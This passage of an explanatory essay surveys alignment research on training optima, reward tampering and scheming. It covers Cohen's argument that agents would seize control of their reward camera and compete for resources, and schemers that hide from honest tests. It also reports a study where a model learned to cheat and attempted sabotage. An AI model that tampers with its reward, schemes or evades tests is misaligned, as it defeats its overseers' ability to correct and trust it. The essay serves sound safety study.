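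The word "optimum" can also refer to different things. Suppose that a wrong answer adds one bit to a model's loss, but causes people to ask ten easier questions afterwards, each of which lowers the loss by half a bit. Giving the wrong answer then reduces the model's total loss over its whole history by four bits. But ordinary supervised training compares each answer with its own label, so it pushes the model away from the wrong answer every time. *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* predicts that training would eventually eliminate such answers. A commenter warned that the opposite could happen if developers also tune the training settings according to overall results. Which optimum is relevant depends on how the training procedure uses the loss.

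A comment on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that if we specified the objective, the data and the prior correctly, the true optimum would be aligned by definition. On this view, the only remaining problem would be that real training searches for the optimum imperfectly, and that this search could be manipulated.

### An agent that tests its own reward

The best-known worrying claim of this kind is that a sufficiently advanced agent has an incentive to interfere with the way it receives reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches this conclusion by analysing an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes.

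Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with an example in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. An agent reads the number through a camera and receives it as its reward. Its past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded. To find out which of the two matters, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, so it starts trying to control what the camera records. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from accidents and from people, so it competes with us for resources.

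Ordinary data can't distinguish between the hypotheses about the box and the camera, but an agent, unlike a passive predictor, can itself produce the observation that would.

The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen restates in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

| Assumption | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does. | Learning |
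| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding. | Learning |
| 3. It has no large inductive bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal. | Learning |
| 4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses is possible, and cheap according to both. | Situation |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough available actions can probably manage it. | Power |
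| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible. | Power |

The three assumptions about learning are based on an ideal agent that weighs hypotheses and plans its experiments. But none of them requires perfect training, and the first requires only human-level ability. A critic therefore can't refute the argument just by pointing out that real training stops early, and would have to show that training produces a different kind of agent.

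A rough calculation shows how much depends on the third and fourth assumptions. Suppose an agent receives 0.9 per step and could get 1 by controlling the camera. Running the experiment means giving up at most one step's reward. If the agent plans a million steps ahead, control would add 100,000 to its total reward, so the experiment is worthwhile if the camera hypothesis has a probability above about one in 100,000. A bias of more than 17 bits against that hypothesis would stop the agent from running it. If the agent plans only 1,000 steps ahead, a bias of about 7 bits is enough.

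Cohen agrees that some agents would have such a bias. To an agent that has only seen chess boards, a world that is just a chess board is much simpler than one with a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that stores the reward. But Cohen expects economically useful agents to work in the real world, often with a pre-trained model of it, which makes the physical hypothesis simple to describe.

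The essay deliberately uses optimistic probabilities and still arrives at a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. It gives only a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by careless developers violates at least one assumption. Most of the remaining chance of avoiding catastrophe comes from laws, or from some group that stops others from building such agents. These are Cohen's personal estimates and don't follow from the formal argument.

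### Reward as a way of shaping habits

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also concludes that, under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term expected reward tampers with the reward mechanism. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, doubts that we can infer much about trained networks from this.

In Turner's account, reward is the number a training algorithm uses to select which computations in a network to strengthen. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network was processing rubbish and bins when it earned the reward, so training strengthens its tidying habits. Later, the robot may work out that the button changes its network. It still has no reason to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

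Theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that certain algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward, but only if the agent explores thoroughly. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but knows of no real training method that has AIXI as its limit.

The length of training matters a lot because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model has tried. If a model would tamper with its reward once in a billion attempts, a run of a million attempts has about a 0.1 percent chance of including any tampering, however large the reward. With unlimited training, the model would eventually tamper with its reward, and training would strengthen that behaviour.

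This protection is weaker for a model that already thinks about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that the original argument did not account for this. Pre-training data includes text about reward and training, so a language model may already have such thoughts for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Turner now says that the question has to be settled by experiments.

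Cohen replies with the example of an agent that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to treat reward as evidence about what counts as success, find out what produces it, and then do that. Cohen argues that once this strategy has worked in many games, the agent will consider it elsewhere too.

A commenter on *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* answered that an agent can form a hypothesis about reward without wanting to act on it. A monk may believe that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but refuse them because they would turn the monk's goals towards the drug and away from things like seeing other people smile. Cohen replied that if an agent deliberately maximises reward, we can work out the consequences without knowing its deeper reasons for doing so.

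Cohen's argument is strongest for agents that see their reward while they work and have to learn from it. It is weaker for a model that follows written instructions and never observes its score during the task. People could lose control of the reward on either view, since the commenter expects that an agent would want to control the process that changes its goals in order to protect the goals it already has.

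AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* gives the long-run version of the argument. With enough training, an AI should acquire the goal of getting reinforced, because trying to get reinforced is arguably the strategy that training reinforces most. The forecast also lists reasons for doubt: humans and their organisations mostly don't turn out this way, and it is unclear what such an AI would do when no reinforcement is coming.

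### Which motivations training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay, combines these rival predictions in one framework. It assesses each possible motivation by how strongly training selects for it and how plausible it was before selection. A motivation is "fit" if the actions it produces preserve its influence over the model until deployment.

Three kinds of motivation could be as fit as possible:

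- Fitness-seekers want reward, or continued influence over the model, for its own sake.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, and need influence to get it. This is the deceptive model from Hubinger's argument.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations that together earn the highest reward, such as wanting to pass the tests and wanting to please the grader.

The motivation developers intend is usually missing from this list because their reward has flaws. Whenever a faulty test rewards the wrong behaviour, a model that does what the developers meant loses reward.

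If training reached its optimum, the intended motivation would therefore lose. According to the essay, this is unlikely because training won't optimise behaviour arbitrarily hard. The essay compares selection to Bayesian updating, in which the hypothesis that gains most can still end up behind one that started with a large lead. Suppose the intended motivation starts 10 bits ahead of reward-seeking. The two earn different rewards on 1 percent of tasks, and each of those tasks shifts the odds by a tenth of a bit towards reward-seeking. After 2,000 tasks the intended motivation still leads by 8 bits, or 256 to 1, and its lead disappears only after 10,000. If the model never produces the behaviour that the faulty tests reward, the odds don't shift at all.

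Pre-training influences the starting odds and may favour the intended motivation, which the training text can describe clearly. Simplicity may favour fitness-seeking and scheming, since one general motivation replaces many special ones. Speed may favour kludges, because a model with ready-made habits doesn't have to work out why reward is useful. A schemer could even become a reward-seeker if training only ever gives it occasion to seek reward and its other goals fade. More training eventually overwhelms some of these influences, such as pre-training, but not all of them.

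Developers also select among models after training. They can run what the essay calls an honest test, credibly offering a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, and the developers can then try to remove the tendency. A schemer, which wants to keep its influence, refuses and stays hidden. The best strategy for earning reward is therefore not the best one for surviving the whole development process, and testing can favour schemers if they are good at avoiding detection.

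*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, adds that the framework leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them or exchanges ideas with other AIs. These influences may turn out to be the most important.

### Do current models pursue their score?

Reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading, is common in current models, which is evidence that training can select for unintended behaviour long before it reaches an optimum. But *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns against treating reward hacking as evidence that a model wants reward. The same behaviour could come from reward-seeking, a wish to look successful, a long-term scheme or a few narrow habits. A much more capable reward-seeker might find new and drastic ways to secure its reward, while a model with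 narrow habits probably would not.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied reward hacking in environments the company used for real training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as attempting sabotage. After ordinary safety training based on conversations, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in some longer autonomous tasks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* cites this model as an example of a motivation limited to certain contexts, which fits a kludge of motivations better than a single desire for reward. The study shows that production training can lead to such behavior, but because the researchers set up the conditions for cheating, it doesn't measure how often this happens.

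Many models also finish reinforcement learning without picking up hacks that their training would have rewarded, because they never tried them. Their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pre-training. This supports Turner's point about exploration, but developers can't rely on models missing such hacks as they become better at finding flaws.

To identify a motive, researchers need situations in which different motives lead to different actions. Honest tests are one example. In July 2026, researchers described another approach, which is to give a model contrasting beliefs. If changing its belief about what earns reward changes what it does, while its instructions stay the same, that is better evidence of reward-seeking than any number of successful hacks.

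### An agent that becomes safe eventually

The reassuring results also have limits. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) starts from the same danger, that a reinforcement learner could take over the world in order to control its reward. Cohen and colleagues remove that incentive with an agent that works in episodes, sealed in a room with a human operator, and cares only about reward in the current episode. The episode ends if the operator leaves the room, so any benefit from power in the outside world would arrive too late to matter to the agent.

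The agent still has to learn that this is its situation. It acts on whichever model of the world currently has the most weight, and early on, that model may be dangerously wrong. The agent is guaranteed, with probability one, to eventually stop acting on such models and never return to them.

The guarantee requires that the agent's hypotheses include the true model of the world and that the room stays sealed. It also assumes that dangerous models need more computing resources than harmless ones that predict equally well. The agent's prior penalises this use of resources only once, while evidence accumulates with every episode. If the penalty gives the true model a million-bit disadvantage against a model that uses fewer resources, and the true model predicts each episode 10 bits better, it makes up the difference after 100,000 episodes.

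Cohen acknowledged in an online discussion that the theorem allows any finite number of bad episodes before then. Each one reduces the weight of the model that caused it, so the bad episodes must end, but a single one could be catastrophic. The theorem assumes that nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, and the discussion produced no concrete bound on how long the dangerous period might last.

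Cohen tentatively suggested that the proof might also work with limited computation. The best model that runs within a fixed budget would replace the true one, and the agent would reach it much sooner. Cohen had no proof of this, and neither did a critic who replied that the best model within such a budget might contain an intelligent predictor with goals of its own.

### An imitator that asks for help

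*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents Cohen's work with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda on imitation, which gives a guarantee that applies from the start. The learner keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the person what to do. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.7 to the person sending an email and 0.3 to waiting, while another assigns 0.5 to each. The learner sends the email with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

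As long as the true model of the person is in the set, the learner never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the person would. The true model is unlikely to drop out. The chance that its weight ever falls below a thousandth of its starting value is at most one in a thousand. The learner asks less often as it rules out other models, but it may ask almost constantly for a very long time if the true model's starting weight is tiny.

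Ordinary training produces one network, so there are no others to compare it with. Training several networks from different starting points might help, but networks trained in the same way tend to make similar mistakes. Another suggestion is to train a network on a huge variety of artificial worlds until it learns to ask when it is unsure. Its good performance would carry over to the real world if the real world were like another draw from the same collection. But a network that can read the internet could probably tell the real world from the artificial ones, so a deceptive network could behave well until it reached the real one.

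Developers of real language models often use a simpler safeguard. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the model for moving away from a base model that predicts human text, and measure the distance by KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty is unreliable when the base model is a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person.

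The inequality behind Solomonoff's error bound helps explain why. Suppose the base model gives a weight of one in a million to the hypothesis that the person would behave harmfully in some unfamiliar situation. The model then gives any course of action at least a millionth of the probability that this hypothesis gives it. A reinforcement learner can therefore switch to the harmful behaviour for a total penalty of about 20 bits, no matter how long it continues. If the base model were a perfect copy of someone who would never act that way, the penalty would be infinite. A base model trained on limited data can't rule the behaviour out, so a penalty that would work perfectly at the optimum may fail before training reaches it.

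### Preferences that behaviour cannot reveal

Some problems would remain even with perfect training. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that observing people's behaviour and preferring simple explanations isn't enough to work out what they want, however much behaviour we observe.

They describe behaviour as the result of a reward function R, which represents what someone wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions. The person's policy π is what they would do in every possible situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π, and many different pairs of p and R produce it. For example, a chess player who leaves the queen undefended and loses may have wanted to win and made a mistake. But the player would make the same move if they wanted to lose and planned perfectly, or if they had no preference and moved out of habit.

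Any policy can be explained by more than one pair of planner and reward. One pair combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Another combines a planner that always picks the worst option with the opposite reward. Since these pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, even unlimited data covering every situation can't distinguish them.

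A preference for short programs doesn't help either. Each of these artificial pairs needs only a description of π and a few fixed instructions. Any pair that produces π, including the true one, contains enough information to reconstruct π, so it can be at most a constant shorter than the artificial pairs. The true pair may well be longer, because it also has to separate the person's wants from their mistakes. An ideal learner with a simplicity prior could therefore predict a person perfectly and still be wrong about what the person wants.

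No experiment on behaviour can distinguish a want from a mistake without some assumption about how the two differ. This problem is more basic than that of the box and the camera, which the agent could solve with a piece of paper. A language model may still distinguish wants from mistakes roughly as people do, because its training text is full of people regretting their mistakes and explaining what they had meant to do. If so, this ability comes from the human judgements in that text, and more computation or a stronger preference for simplicity could not replace them.
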